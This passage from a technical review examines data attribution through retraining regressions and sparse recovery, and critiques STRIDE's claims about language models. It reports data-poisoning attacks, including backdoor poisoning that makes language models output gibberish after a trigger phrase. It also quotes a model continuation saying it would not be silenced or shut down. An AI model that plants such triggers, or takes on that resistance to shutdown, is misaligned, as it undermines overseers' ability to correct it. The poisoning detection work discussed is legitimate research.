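| CIFAR-10, subtle changes | 10/4,960 | Last layer only | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| Handwriting, by writer | 10/3,578 | From scratch | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 poisons | 50/50,000 | Fine-tuning | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
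| CIFAR-10, 20 poisons | 20/49,970 | Fine-tuning | 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet, by web source | 5/5,025 | Fine-tuning | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Book reviews, by user group | 11/1,000 | Fine-tuning | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

In the first test, the method found about 27 of the 50 poisoned images and made roughly one false selection, consistent with the coin-flip argument. Without knockoffs, the lasso had a precision of 88.3% and a recall of 60.9%, so knockoffs removed most of the false selections but also a few true ones.

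The lasso also did much better than comparing the average output with and without each example, which had a precision of 28.5% at the same recall of 60.9%. Both methods estimate the same AME, but the comparison treats the effects of all the other examples as noise. The lasso accounts for the large effects jointly, which leaves less noise in each estimate.

Lin and colleagues reduced training time by fine-tuning, which meant starting each network from the one trained on all the data and continuing to train it on the subset. This took 7.9 seconds per network, compared with 108.5 for training from scratch. Run one after another, the 18,700 fine-tuned networks in the table would take about 41 hours, while the 12,500 trained from scratch would take about 16 days. But fine-tuned networks gave noisier results. With 20 poisoned images and about 2,500 networks, recall was 0.8% for fine-tuning and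 58.8% for training from scratch.

The method's selections were specific to each prediction. When three attacks poisoned 20 images each, it identified the attack behind each wrong label with precision above 96% and recall between 65% and 90%. By contrast, a method for finding unusual training data grouped nearly all the poisoned images together. Representer weights sometimes worked as well as the AME, but only after Lin and colleagues tuned them using the true answers. At the same recall as the AME, representer weights had a precision of 99.9% with 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 68.9% with 20.

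Grouping can make large searches feasible. Lin and colleagues searched for 15 poisoned reviewers among 307,159, looking first for suspicious groups of about 1,000 reviewers and then for individuals within those groups. With 1,588 networks, this two-stage search found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false selections, while a direct search with the same number of networks found none.

These tests are the best evidence that a retraining regression can select the right examples. They also favour the method, because an attack gives a small set of examples a strong effect that the rest of the data do not share. The lasso failed to converge within an hour on 4 of 39 ordinary CIFAR-10 predictions, possibly because those 4 had no sparse solution. Removing the selected images from the training set and retraining lowered the network's confidence more than removing random images of the same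 class, but the predicted label often stayed the same.

### Predicting the outputs of new networks

Ilyas and colleagues studied ordinary predictions on a larger scale, training 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one processor, so training them all that way would take about 59 days. To test the datamodels, they drew new random halves, trained 100 networks on each, and compared the average margin with the datamodels' prediction. The correlation was above 0.99 across all test photographs and subsets together.

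Pooling the photographs makes this number hard to interpret, because some photographs have much larger margins than others whatever the subset. Suppose average margins vary ten times as much between photographs as a single photograph's margin varies between subsets. A predictor that always output each photograph's average margin, whatever the subset, would then have a pooled correlation of 0.995.

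The noise in training also suggests that pooling raised the correlation. Vary and colleagues found a typical noise ratio of 3.43 for CIFAR-10 networks. At that ratio, averaging 100 networks leaves enough noise that even a perfect predictor's correlation for a typical photograph would be at most 0.983. Ilyas and colleagues do show three individual photographs for which the predictions closely follow the actual margins.

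A result in their appendix gives a better idea of accuracy for individual photographs. Using 100,000 networks, the lasso's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with the margins of new networks. With a noise ratio of 3.43, even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.46 on single networks. The correlation with the average margin would therefore be about 0.7, so the datamodels account for roughly half of the variance that the choice of data causes. Using all 300,000 networks should improve the predictions.

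Without the penalty, a regression fitted to all 300,000 networks predicted new outputs less accurately than a lasso with a well-chosen penalty fitted to 10,000. But better prediction is not evidence that the lasso selected the true support.

### Removing groups of images

The training sets that matter for an explanation leave out a few chosen images and keep the rest, so they differ greatly from random halves. Ilyas and colleagues therefore removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time from the full training set, retrained 20 networks, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the removed images' coefficients. They chose the images by datamodel coefficient, by similarity to the photograph, or by one of two gradient-based influence scores. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite photographs.

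These correlations also combine results from different photographs and from removals of very different sizes, but they show that coefficients estimated from random halves of the training set can predict the effects of targeted removals. Predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, though the correlation remained high.

They also removed up to 2,560 randomly chosen images to which the lasso had given coefficients of zero, and this had a negligible effect on the margin. This is evidence that the lasso did not miss many images with large effects. However, a random group could easily omit a few important images that the lasso missed, and the test cannot show whether all the images with nonzero coefficients belong in the support.

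To estimate how many training images they would have to remove to change a predicted label, Ilyas and colleagues removed the images with the largest coefficients in steps, retrained after each step, and interpolated to find where the average margin reached zero. Removing that many images caused the model to misclassify only 67% of the photographs, so they increased each estimate by 20%, which raised the share to 92%.

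According to the paper's introduction, removing fewer than 200 images is enough for half of the test photographs, but the results section gives 250 or fewer. The 20% increase may explain the difference, since 1.2 × 200 is 240. The figure of 250 is safer to use because it comes from the final estimates, which include the increase.

The datamodels found much smaller groups than the other methods. To get a fifth of the photographs misclassified, the best alternative needed more than 600 removals per photograph, while the datamodels needed fewer than 40. Changing the labels of the selected images was even more effective than removing them. For half of the photographs, 35 wrong labels per photograph were enough to change the prediction.

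If removing a group of images changes the label, the group as a whole is necessary for the original label. Some images in the group may still contribute nothing, and removing a different group of the same size might also change the label. The group may differ from the support, which contains every image with an effect, including those whose removal would never change the label.

### Choices that affect the selection

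A retraining regression requires choosing the subset size, the output to record, the penalty and the number of networks to train. Each choice can change which examples the lasso selects.

Small subsets reveal the effects of large groups of images. Ilyas and colleagues explain that for a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky, large subsets nearly always include enough similar planes, so the margin hardly varies and no image receives much weight. Large subsets work better for an unusual photograph whose label depends on a few images. In Lin and colleagues' test with 50 poisoned images, including each image with probability 1/2 gave a recall of only 3.2%, because the roughly 25 poisoned images in each subset were nearly always enough for the attack to succeed. No single probability worked best in all of their tests, or even for all predictions in one test.

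Coefficients estimated from small subsets describe much less accurate networks than the one that made the prediction. Ilyas and colleagues' networks had an accuracy of 93.0% when trained on all of CIFAR-10, 89.6% on half of it and 71.6% on a tenth.

The output should vary from subset to subset, but more than 30% of CIFAR-10 test photographs were always classified correctly or always incorrectly, so a regression on correctness could not estimate any effects for them. Margins still vary for these photographs, and over repeated training runs they follow a roughly Gaussian distribution, which suits least squares. When effects were estimated from 100,000 networks by simple differences of averages, using margins instead of correctness raised the average rank correlation with new outputs from 0.05 to 0.21.

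For each photograph, Ilyas and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best predictions of held-out networks' outputs. A penalty chosen this way can let in irrelevant examples with small coefficients, since they do little harm to prediction. For the poisoning tests, Lin and colleagues used the largest penalty whose cross-validation error was within one standard deviation of the best. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, this penalty selected few images or none, so they switched to the one that gave the best predictions. The length of the list of selected examples therefore depends partly on how the experimenter chooses the penalty.

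We can roughly estimate how many networks are needed to detect the effects of individual examples. Suppose each network is trained on a random half of the examples, with membership in that half coded as ±1, and let σ² be the variance of the training noise.

1. To exclude irrelevant examples, the lasso needs a penalty that sets coefficients below about σ√(2 log N/M) to zero.
2. The squares of the true coefficients add up to at most the variance that the choice of data causes, which is σ²/3.43 at Vary and colleagues' typical noise ratio.
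3. Dividing this total by the square of the smallest detectable coefficient leaves room for at most M/(3.43 × 2 log N) detectable examples, or M/74 for N = 50,000.

1,000 networks are enough to identify at most about 13 examples, and 12,500 are enough for at most about 170. These limits assume the best case, in which a few equal effects account for all of the variance from the data. If ten equally important images account for only a tenth of that variance, detecting them takes about 7,400 networks.

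### Reducing the cost

The number of networks that must be trained has been the main obstacle to wider use. Ilyas and colleagues trained about three million networks on CIFAR-10 across all the subset sizes they tried. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) notes that even a less demanding application of datamodels, making a network behave as if it had never seen certain data, took more than 10,000 networks.

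In recent work, Heidari and colleagues still retrain networks but reduce the number of columns by assigning the training data to groups and recording which groups each network was trained on. In one experiment with 24 groups, they used at most 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets. They also replace the linear regression with a model that can represent joint effects. When they fine-tuned a language model on facts, this replacement raised the share of variance explained on new subsets from 0.579 to 0.668. Grouping makes the explanation coarser, since a group's coefficient does not identify the individual examples responsible.

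Vary and colleagues instead reduce the computation needed to check the predictions. They train two networks on each subset to estimate the training noise, then correct the correlation for it. This method needed two to five times fewer networks in total to reproduce the score that five networks per subset would give.

Training noise was much lower in language models than in CIFAR-10 networks. The ratio of noise to data variance was 0.19 for BERT, a small language model, on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With a lower ratio, fewer networks are needed to detect the same number of examples. But training a large language model even a few hundred times is still too expensive, so methods such as STRIDE simulate the retraining instead.

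## Simulating the retraining for language models

STRIDE, which Dagli and colleagues published in June 2026, is the most direct application of sparse recovery to language models. It simulates retraining on subsets of the training data by applying small learned adjustments to the model's activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) instead of retraining the model. It then uses a lasso to estimate the influence of individual training examples.

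### From subsets to scores

The largest experiment attributes the outputs of a model with 1.38 billion parameters to about 11.4 million training examples. The procedure has four steps.

1. Assign each training example to 10 of 1,000 subsets at random, so that each subset holds about 114,000 examples.
2. Learn a steering operator for each subset while the model stays frozen. A shared network compresses the activations at one layer to 32 numbers, the operator multiplies these by 32 numbers of its own, and a shared linear map adds the result back to the activations.
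3. Run the model on a given text with each operator in turn, and record how much the operator lowers the loss (the model's error in predicting the next word). This gives 1,000 responses.
4. Fit a lasso that predicts the responses from the membership matrix. The coefficients are the influence scores.

The operators' training loss has three terms. The fidelity loss rewards an operator for improving the model's predictions on the examples in its subset. The stability loss penalises changes to the predictions on other examples. The linearity loss penalises responses that are not sums of separate effects.

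An operator only loosely imitates the removal of data. Dagli and colleagues define a subset's effect as the change in loss when the model is trained without it. But the operator starts from a model trained on every example and improves its predictions on the subset, which is more like extra training on those examples. Fitting the operators involves no retrained models, so only the later evaluation connects them with real retraining.

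The listed settings also leave most examples unused. Training runs for 10,000 iterations, each drawing 2 examples from each of 8 subsets for the fidelity loss, for a total of 160,000 draws, or 160 per operator. Only about one example in 70 helps train any of its ten operators, and almost none helps train more than two. The membership matrix nevertheless has ten ones for every example, as if all ten responses contained its influence. For most examples, a nonzero coefficient must therefore come from chance or from other examples in the same subsets.

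### Accuracy and cost

Dagli and colleagues used four Nanochat models, which are small and open-source, for the evaluation. For each size, they computed the LDS on 500 test texts, with 256 random subsets that each kept about 30% of the data.

| Method | What it compares or measures | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B | Hours at 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Responses to steering operators | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
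| AirRep | Text embeddings trained for attribution | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | – | 116 |
| LoGRA | Compressed gradients | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52 |
| GTE | General-purpose text embeddings | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| TF-IDF | Shared words | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |

STRIDE had the highest score at every size. It was reportedly twelve times faster than AirRep, though AirRep's run time at the largest size was extrapolated. GTE, which doesn't use the model, was three times faster than STRIDE. Training the operators took about nine of STRIDE's ten hours, and each additional text takes about seven seconds.

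Accuracy varies widely between texts. At 1.38 billion parameters, the standard deviation across texts was 0.131, so if the scores follow a bell curve, about one text in ten has a negative LDS. The Pearson correlation at this size was 0.122, which corresponds to about 1.5% of the variance.

Much of this accuracy may not come from identifying individual examples. As long as the adjustments are small, an operator's response is approximately the dot product of its 32 numbers with 32 numbers that depend on the text. The 1,000 responses to any text are then combinations of the same 32 patterns. If different texts depended on different small sets of examples, 33 texts would generally need 33 independent patterns. Yet operators with only four numbers each reached an LDS of 0.126 on the smallest model, compared with 0.158 for the full version. The operators that Dagli and colleagues released have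 16 numbers each and score almost as well as those with 32.

### The expander condition

The theorem behind STRIDE applies when every column of the membership matrix M has the same number of ones, d. For a group T of |T| examples, let Γ(T) be the collection of subsets that contain at least one of them. If no two examples in T shared a subset, Γ(T) would have d|T| members. The matrix is a (2k, ε)-expander if

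|Γ(T)| ≥ (1 − ε)·d·|T| for every group T of at most 2k examples

In words, any small group of examples must be spread over almost as many different subsets as possible. Suppose this holds with ε < 1/6 and the true influences w have at most k nonzero entries. Then w is the only solution of

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Mz = Mw

The proof takes any solution z and shows that it equals w.

1. Let h = z − w. Both vectors give the same responses, so Mh = 0.
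2. Let T be the support of w. Any weight that z has outside T must be offset by a saving on T, or the sum of absolute values would exceed that of w. At least half of the total absolute weight of h therefore lies on T.
3. The examples in T share few subsets, so their effects can hardly cancel each other. The other examples would have to cancel them, but expansion also limits how many of their memberships fall in the same subsets. Working this out, T can hold at most a share 2ε/(1 − 2ε) of the weight of h.
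4. For ε < 1/6 this share is below one half, which contradicts step 2 unless h = 0.

In *Combining geometry and combinatorics*, Berinde, Gilbert and colleagues (2008) connected expanders with sparse recovery by linear programming. They needed a new condition because a binary matrix with few ones per column cannot satisfy the restricted isometry property unless its number of rows grows at least as fast as k².

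The guarantee also covers approximate sparsity, where the total error ‖z − w‖₁ is at most a constant times the sum of the absolute influences outside the k largest. The constant is 4 for ε = 1/10 and grows without limit as ε approaches 1/6. If the 50 largest influences made up 80% of the total, the bound for ε = 1/10 would allow an error as large as those 50 influences combined.

Dagli and colleagues describe the theorem as an identifiability result. It would guarantee recovery "if the additive model were exact and w(x) were k-sparse", where w(x) is the list of influences on text x. Because their responses are only approximately additive, they use the lasso instead of requiring an exact fit.

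### Are 1,000 subsets enough?

Suitable random expanders exist when the number of subsets is at least a constant times k log(n/k). For k = 50 and n = 11.4 million, k log(n/k) is 50 × 12.34, or about 617. On their project page, Dagli and colleagues compare 617 with the 1,000 subsets they used and conclude that 1,000 is enough, but in doing so they treat the unknown constant as 1.

With k = 50, the condition requires every group of 100 examples, which has 1,000 memberships in total, to cover more than 833 different subsets. But 100 random examples cover only 1,000 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 634, on average, so even a typical group violates the condition.

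Putting each example in more subsets would require many more subsets in total. *Robust Sparse Recovery with Sparse Bernoulli matrices via Expanders* (Abdalla, 2021) restates a standard theorem for random designs in which each example belongs to about (1/ε)·log(en/2k) subsets, where e is about 2.718. Here that number is at least 76, while STRIDE uses 10. A group of 100 examples would then have to belong to more than 6,300 different subsets between them.

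The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the lasso might still recover many sets of influential examples. But Wainwright's threshold for independent Gaussian columns suggests that, without noise, 1,000 measurements would be enough to recover only about 30 relevant examples among 11.4 million, and recovering 50 would take about 1,625 measurements.

### Sparse and dense subsets

Dagli and colleagues give indirect evidence for the expander design. When they tried a dense design instead, in which each subset includes each example with probability 1/2, the LDS fell by 14% to 19%, for instance from 0.167 to 0.138 on the largest model. They point out that two examples in the dense design share about half of their subsets, while the expander condition allows them to share less than a third.

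The sparse design fails the same test, which allows two examples that are each in ten subsets to share at most three. Most pairs share none, but 11.4 million examples form about 65 trillion pairs, and roughly 67 million of these should share four or more subsets by chance. The theorem therefore does not cover the sparse design, even for k = 1.

Sparse recovery is still possible with the dense design, even though it fails the expander condition. *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements* (2016) proves that dense random matrices of 0s and 1s allow robust recovery from a number of measurements proportional to k log(n/k). Abdalla describes a simpler argument for noiseless data when each entry is 1 with probability 1/2. Recoding the entries as −1 and +1 gives a matrix of random signs, which satisfies the restricted isometry property when it has enough rows.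 The resulting guarantee also holds for the original matrix if a row of ones is added to it.

The drop in LDS could have other causes. The lasso in STRIDE's published formula has no intercept, and without one the dense columns have cosines of about 0.5 with each other, while the sparse columns average about 0.01. Each dense subset would also hold 5.7 million examples and share half of them with any other subset. If the operators still trained on 160 draws each, their responses would carry little information about the differences between such subsets.

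### Additivity by training

The linearity loss makes the operators' responses more additive. Removing it lowered the LDS by between 39% and 46%, leaving it at 0.092 on the largest model. The lasso evidently works better when the simulated responses are closer to additive. But the loss acts only on the operators, so real retraining may still involve interactions that they have learned to leave out.

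The final regression cannot show whether the responses came from an additive process, because with 1,000 rows and 11.4 million columns, some set of coefficients reproduces any 1,000 responses exactly.

### How many examples the lasso can select

On the Nanochat models, the lasso selected a median of 53 to 56 examples per text. Dagli and colleagues also plot how concentrated the scores are on small image datasets and present this as support for the sparsity assumption. But the lasso produced these scores, so most would be zero whether or not the assumption held.

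The penalty was high, at 0.8 times the smallest value at which the lasso selects nothing. At that setting, the lasso selects roughly the columns whose dot product with the responses is within 20% of the largest. If the responses were pure Gaussian noise, about 150 of the 11.4 million columns would fall in that range, and the lasso would keep fewer because many of them overlap. A list of about 55 examples is therefore not evidence that the text depends on few examples.

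The number of measurements also limits the length of the list. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that a unique lasso solution has no more nonzero coefficients than measurements. With 1,000 measurements, for example, a unique solution can select at most 1,000 examples.

1. The 1,001 selected columns have only 1,000 entries each, so they are linearly dependent. Some nonzero change v to the selected coefficients leaves every fitted response the same.
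2. A small enough multiple of v changes no signs, so it changes the penalty in proportion to its size.
3. If the penalty changes at all, moving along v in one direction lowers it, and the original coefficients were not optimal. If the penalty stays the same, the new coefficients are equally good, and the solution was not unique.

The fine-tuning results conflict with this limit. In these experiments, Dagli and colleagues attributed the outputs of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to its fine-tuning examples.

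| Dataset | Training examples | STRIDE's LDS | AirRep's LDS | Median number selected by STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 51,760 | 0.243 | 0.226 | 16,732 |
| Tulu | 100,000 | 0.161 | 0.151 | 36,014 |
| FLAN | 100,000 | 0.193 | 0.211 | 32,873 |
| SafeRLHF | 251,963 | 0.400 | 0.461 | 80,672 |

The appendix lists 1,000 subsets for training the operators and gives no other number for fine-tuning. The 5 to 100 subsets mentioned elsewhere are for computing the LDS, and the SafeRLHF scores use only five. With 1,000 measurements, lists of 17,000 to 81,000 examples cannot be unique lasso solutions. The SafeRLHF statistics also contradict each other. If 68% of the scores are zero, their Gini coefficient, which measures concentration from 0 to 1, must be at least 0.68, but the reported value is 0.12.

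One possible explanation is that several solutions tie. A common sufficient condition for a unique solution is that the columns are in general position, which here means that no hyperplane contains more than 1,000 of them. STRIDE's columns violate this condition because each column sums to ten, which puts them all in a single hyperplane. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives a necessary and sufficient criterion, but no one has reported checking it for this design.

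Ties between solutions are especially likely when the coefficients are non-negative. When every example is in ten subsets, the fitted responses add up to ten times the sum of the coefficients. If no coefficient is negative, that sum is also the quantity that the lasso penalises. All non-negative solutions with the same fitted responses therefore have the same penalty, so the lasso doesn't favour a short list of examples over a long one. Stopping the optimisation too early could also have produced the long lists.

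### Looking for leaked test problems

To test attribution methods on data where the responsible training examples were known, Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text mixed with 100 copies each of selected problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The models solved 82% to 90% of these leaked problems but only 10% to 12% of the others. An attribution method succeeded on a leaked problem if it placed the problem's training copy among its 100 highest or 100 lowest scores.

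| Method | Leaked problems found |
|---|---|
| STRIDE alone | 32.6% |
| LoGRA alone | 62.1% |
| LoGRA and STRIDE together | 74.2% |

STRIDE found about half as many leaks as LoGRA, though it found some that LoGRA missed. How much using both methods improves on LoGRA alone is uncertain, because LoGRA's figure covers nine models, while the figures for STRIDE and the combination cover seven. Using both also means looking at up to 400 examples per problem instead of 200.

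Some of STRIDE's successes are doubtful too. Its scores in this experiment are never negative, so the 100 lowest are all zero. The 32.6% therefore includes problems for which STRIDE gave the training copy no influence. In one model that the paper examines more closely, the copy's average score was 1.00, while the highest score of any training example averaged 7.44. For problems that had not leaked, the highest score averaged 7.07, so the highest score hardly distinguishes leaked problems from the rest.

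AirRep ranked the copy among its top ten for 91.9% of the leaked problems, but mainly because the texts were identical. It was no better at finding copies of problems the model had memorised than copies of problems the model had not memorised.

The scores were useful for choosing training data, but so were much simpler ones. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a new model on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples for each of 66 tasks in FLAN. The average score for word overlap with the reference answers was 49.7 for STRIDE, 49.5 for TF-IDF and 43.0 for random examples.

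They tested STRIDE's top-ranked examples by removing them and retraining, but only with small models for images and tabular data. On three datasets, removing these examples lowered the probability of the original prediction more than removing random ones did. For the larger language models, they present only individual cases. In one, they asked OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, to continue a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, and it wrote that it would not be silenced or stopped. The training text that STRIDE ranked highest was advice to federal contractors about a government shutdown. The two texts share a word, but no one has retrained the model without the advice to see whether its continuation would change.

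## Checking whether a prediction depends on few examples

Random subsets can satisfy the condition on the columns, but the network and its training data determine whether a prediction depends on few examples. A lasso forces most influence estimates to zero, so its short list, such as STRIDE's 55 or so examples per text, is not evidence of sparsity. Testing for sparsity requires influence estimates from a method without this constraint.

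### Guarantees under approximate sparsity

In a real network, almost every training example probably has some small effect on a prediction. If so, the true support contains nearly the whole training set, and recovering it would not give a short list. The realistic aims are to estimate the influences accurately and to find the largest ones.

Let tₖ be the sum of the absolute influences outside the k largest. Candès, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, studied the method that minimises ‖w‖₁ among all coefficients that fit the responses to within a noise level ε. If the columns have length 1 and satisfy a form of the restricted isometry property for groups of up to 4k columns, then

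‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ C₁ε + C₂·tₖ/√k

With an isometry constant of 1/5, C₁ is about 12 and C₂ about 8.8. The second term remains even when there is no noise.

The lasso has a similar bound, which *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (2010) derives from a more general theorem. Suppose λ is at least twice the largest dot product of the noise with any column, and the columns satisfy a relative of the restricted eigenvalue condition with constant κ. Apart from a tolerance term that can be zero under exact sparsity,

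‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ 9(λ/n)²k/κ² + 4(λ/n)·tₖ/κ

The bound holds for every k, so we can choose the k that minimizes it. Counting one more example among the k raises the first term by 9(λ/n)²/κ² and lowers the second by 4(λ/n)/κ times that example's influence. The best k is therefore the number of examples with an influence above 2.25λ/(nκ), and smaller influences count as error in the bound.

For retraining regressions, Lin and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee in which the error bound has a minimum for each k. The bound applies only up to a certain number of networks, where it equals a constant times tₖ/√k. Training more networks lowers it further only if k also grows, which means a longer list.

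### Two power laws

Suppose we rank 50,000 training images from most to least influential, and the image at rank i has an influence proportional to 1/i in one case and 1/i² in another. In each case, we can scale the influences so that their absolute values add up to 1.

| | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most influential image | 8.8% | 61% |
| Share of the top 50 | 39% | 99% |
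| Share that a 50-image explanation omits | 61% | 1.2% |
| Images needed for 90% of the total | About 16,000 | 6 |
| Length of w | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Noiseless error bound for k = 50 | 0.75 | 0.015 |

With exponent 1, a 50-image explanation omits most of the influence. If the effects add up and all have the same sign, removing the 49,950 unlisted images would change the output about one and a half times as much as removing the 50 listed ones. The error bound of Candès and colleagues is also useless here, because an estimate of zero for every image would already satisfy it, with an error of only 0.11.

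With exponent 2, the explanation omits very little and the bound is about 2% of the length of w. Even so, only the top four images are certain to pass a cutoff of 0.015, because only their influences exceed 0.03, twice the bound. The end of the list is close to arbitrary with either exponent, because the 50th influence is only 2% larger than the 51st with exponent 1 and 4% larger with exponent 2.

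A short list of images can accurately predict the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets and still omit much of the total influence. If each image is in the training set with probability 1/2, an image with influence w contributes w²/4 to the variance of the output, so large influences count for much more than small ones. Even with exponent 1, the top 50 images account for 99% of the variance due to the choice of data. A list of those 50 could therefore predict the outputs almost perfectly while leaving out 61% of the total influence.

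### Evidence that influence is concentrated

Rare images provide some of the best evidence for sparse influence. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of MNIST, 4,000 on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet. They measured a training image's influence on a test image as the difference in accuracy on the test image between networks trained with and without the training image. This estimate uses no sparsity penalty. The same difference, measured on the training image itself, shows how much the networks memorised its label.

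They then looked for pairs of images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

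The two images in a pair usually looked very similar, and influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained, accuracy on the test images in those pairs fell from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

For these test images, an explanation with one or two training images captures a real dependence but is incomplete, since the retrained networks still classified 45% of the test images correctly. The experiment also cannot detect small influences. With 4,000 networks, the standard error of an estimate can be as large as 0.017, so fifteen images with an influence of 0.01 each could together matter as much as one image at the threshold and remain undetected. And 91% of the CIFAR-100 test images were not in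 any pair.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster method that keeps the features of a fully trained network and retrains only the last layer. It found 38 memorised training images in CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The features already encoded most of the memorised examples, so a method that freezes the features would miss this kind of dependence.

Mislabelled examples are an extreme case. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes a picture of a cat with the label "chair". A network can learn to predict "chair" for that picture, but it would not do so if the picture were missing from the training set, so this one example is enough to explain the prediction.

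Poisoning can make a behaviour depend on a tiny share of the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded at every size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, and failed with 100. It also succeeded with 500, so a model poisoned with 500 documents would probably still respond to the trigger if it had been trained without half of them. Even when a behaviour depends on so little of the data, ten documents would not be a sufficient explanation, and no particular ten would be necessary.

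Lin and colleagues call exact sparsity a strong assumption, but they expect it to hold approximately in cases such as corrupted data and predictions on unusual inputs.

### Evidence that influence is spread out

Typical predictions seem to depend on more examples, since Ilyas and colleagues often had to remove hundreds of CIFAR-10 images to change a label.

For large language models, most of the evidence comes from influence functions. These use gradients and an approximation of the loss's curvature to estimate how an output's log-probability would change if a given text appeared one more time in the training data. They give every text a score, without a sparsity penalty. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted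 for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output.

Grosse and colleagues call this distribution highly sparse, but 1% of a scan of five million sequences is 50,000 sequences. Individual influences were also small. An influence of 1 would multiply an output's probability by about 2.7, and no sequence had an influence that high on any of the eight outputs they plotted for the largest model. The outputs contained much more information than an influence of 1 would account for, so they concluded that the model had learned them from many sequences collectively.

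For most outputs, the top 500 influences followed a power law. The reported exponents of the distribution for the three most concentrated outputs were 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57. The paper's statements about infinite moments imply that these are exponents of the density. If so, influence was proportional to rank raised to the power −0.91, −0.78 and −0.64, respectively. Under the formula printed in the paper, influence would decline even more slowly with rank. Either way, these outputs were less concentrated at the top than the exponent-1 example, in which 50 images held 39% of the total.

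Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared facts with reasoning. They scored five million documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. We might expect a fact to depend on a few documents and a reasoning skill on many, and three of their results support this:

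- The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.
- Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to the information in the output.
- The same documents tended to influence different questions of the same mathematical type. In the smaller model, the scores for two questions about the slope of a line had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for two factual questions.

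The shape of the distribution, however, is weak evidence for the opposite. Among the top 500 documents, influence declined with an average exponent of between 0.32 and 0.38, and in the larger model it declined somewhat more steeply for reasoning than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also warn that the difference could be noise. For the question with the steepest decline, about the slope of a line, the most influential document was about a lunar eclipse.

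These exponents are far too small for a few examples to explain a prediction. If 50,000 influences fell off with an exponent of 0.35 throughout, the top 50 would make up about 1% of the total and account for about 10% of the variance on random subsets.

Both studies searched only part of the training data. If an output depended on a few documents outside the sample, the influence on that output would look more spread out than it is. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for their reasoning questions, partly because the sample included documents with answers to many of the reasoning steps, and those documents did not rank highly.

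Influence functions can also rank the wrong texts highest. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested them on grammatical patterns and facts for which the relevant training data were known. For sentences with "there is" and similar constructions, up to 86% of the highest-ranked texts were relevant, but for facts, at most 35% of the top ten were. For reflexive pronouns such as "herself", influence functions reached only 30%, while a standard keyword search found relevant texts every time. The measured exponents may therefore partly reflect errors in the scores.

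Retraining gives stronger evidence for one general skill. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "B" more likely after the next "A". In models with 14 to 160 million parameters, the top 10% of training samples accounted for up to half of the total influence on these heads. Many of these samples were highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML code.

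When Chen and colleagues blocked learning from at most 10% of the samples, chosen for their high influence, the heads developed later or more weakly, though the models eventually reached similar scores. Blocking the same number of random samples made little difference. The heads kept developing even when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the samples during the critical period, and influential samples from other stages of training worked as replacements. The most influential samples therefore affected how fast the skill developed, but the model could learn it from many different samples.

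A short list of training examples is most likely to explain predictions that depend on near-duplicates, rare examples, wrong labels or poisoned data. The evidence suggests that ordinary predictions and general skills depend on many small influences. Facts fall in between, depending on how often the training data repeat them.

### A check for a particular prediction

When retraining is affordable, the following procedure tests whether a given prediction depends on few examples.

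1. Train three separate groups of networks on random halves of the data.
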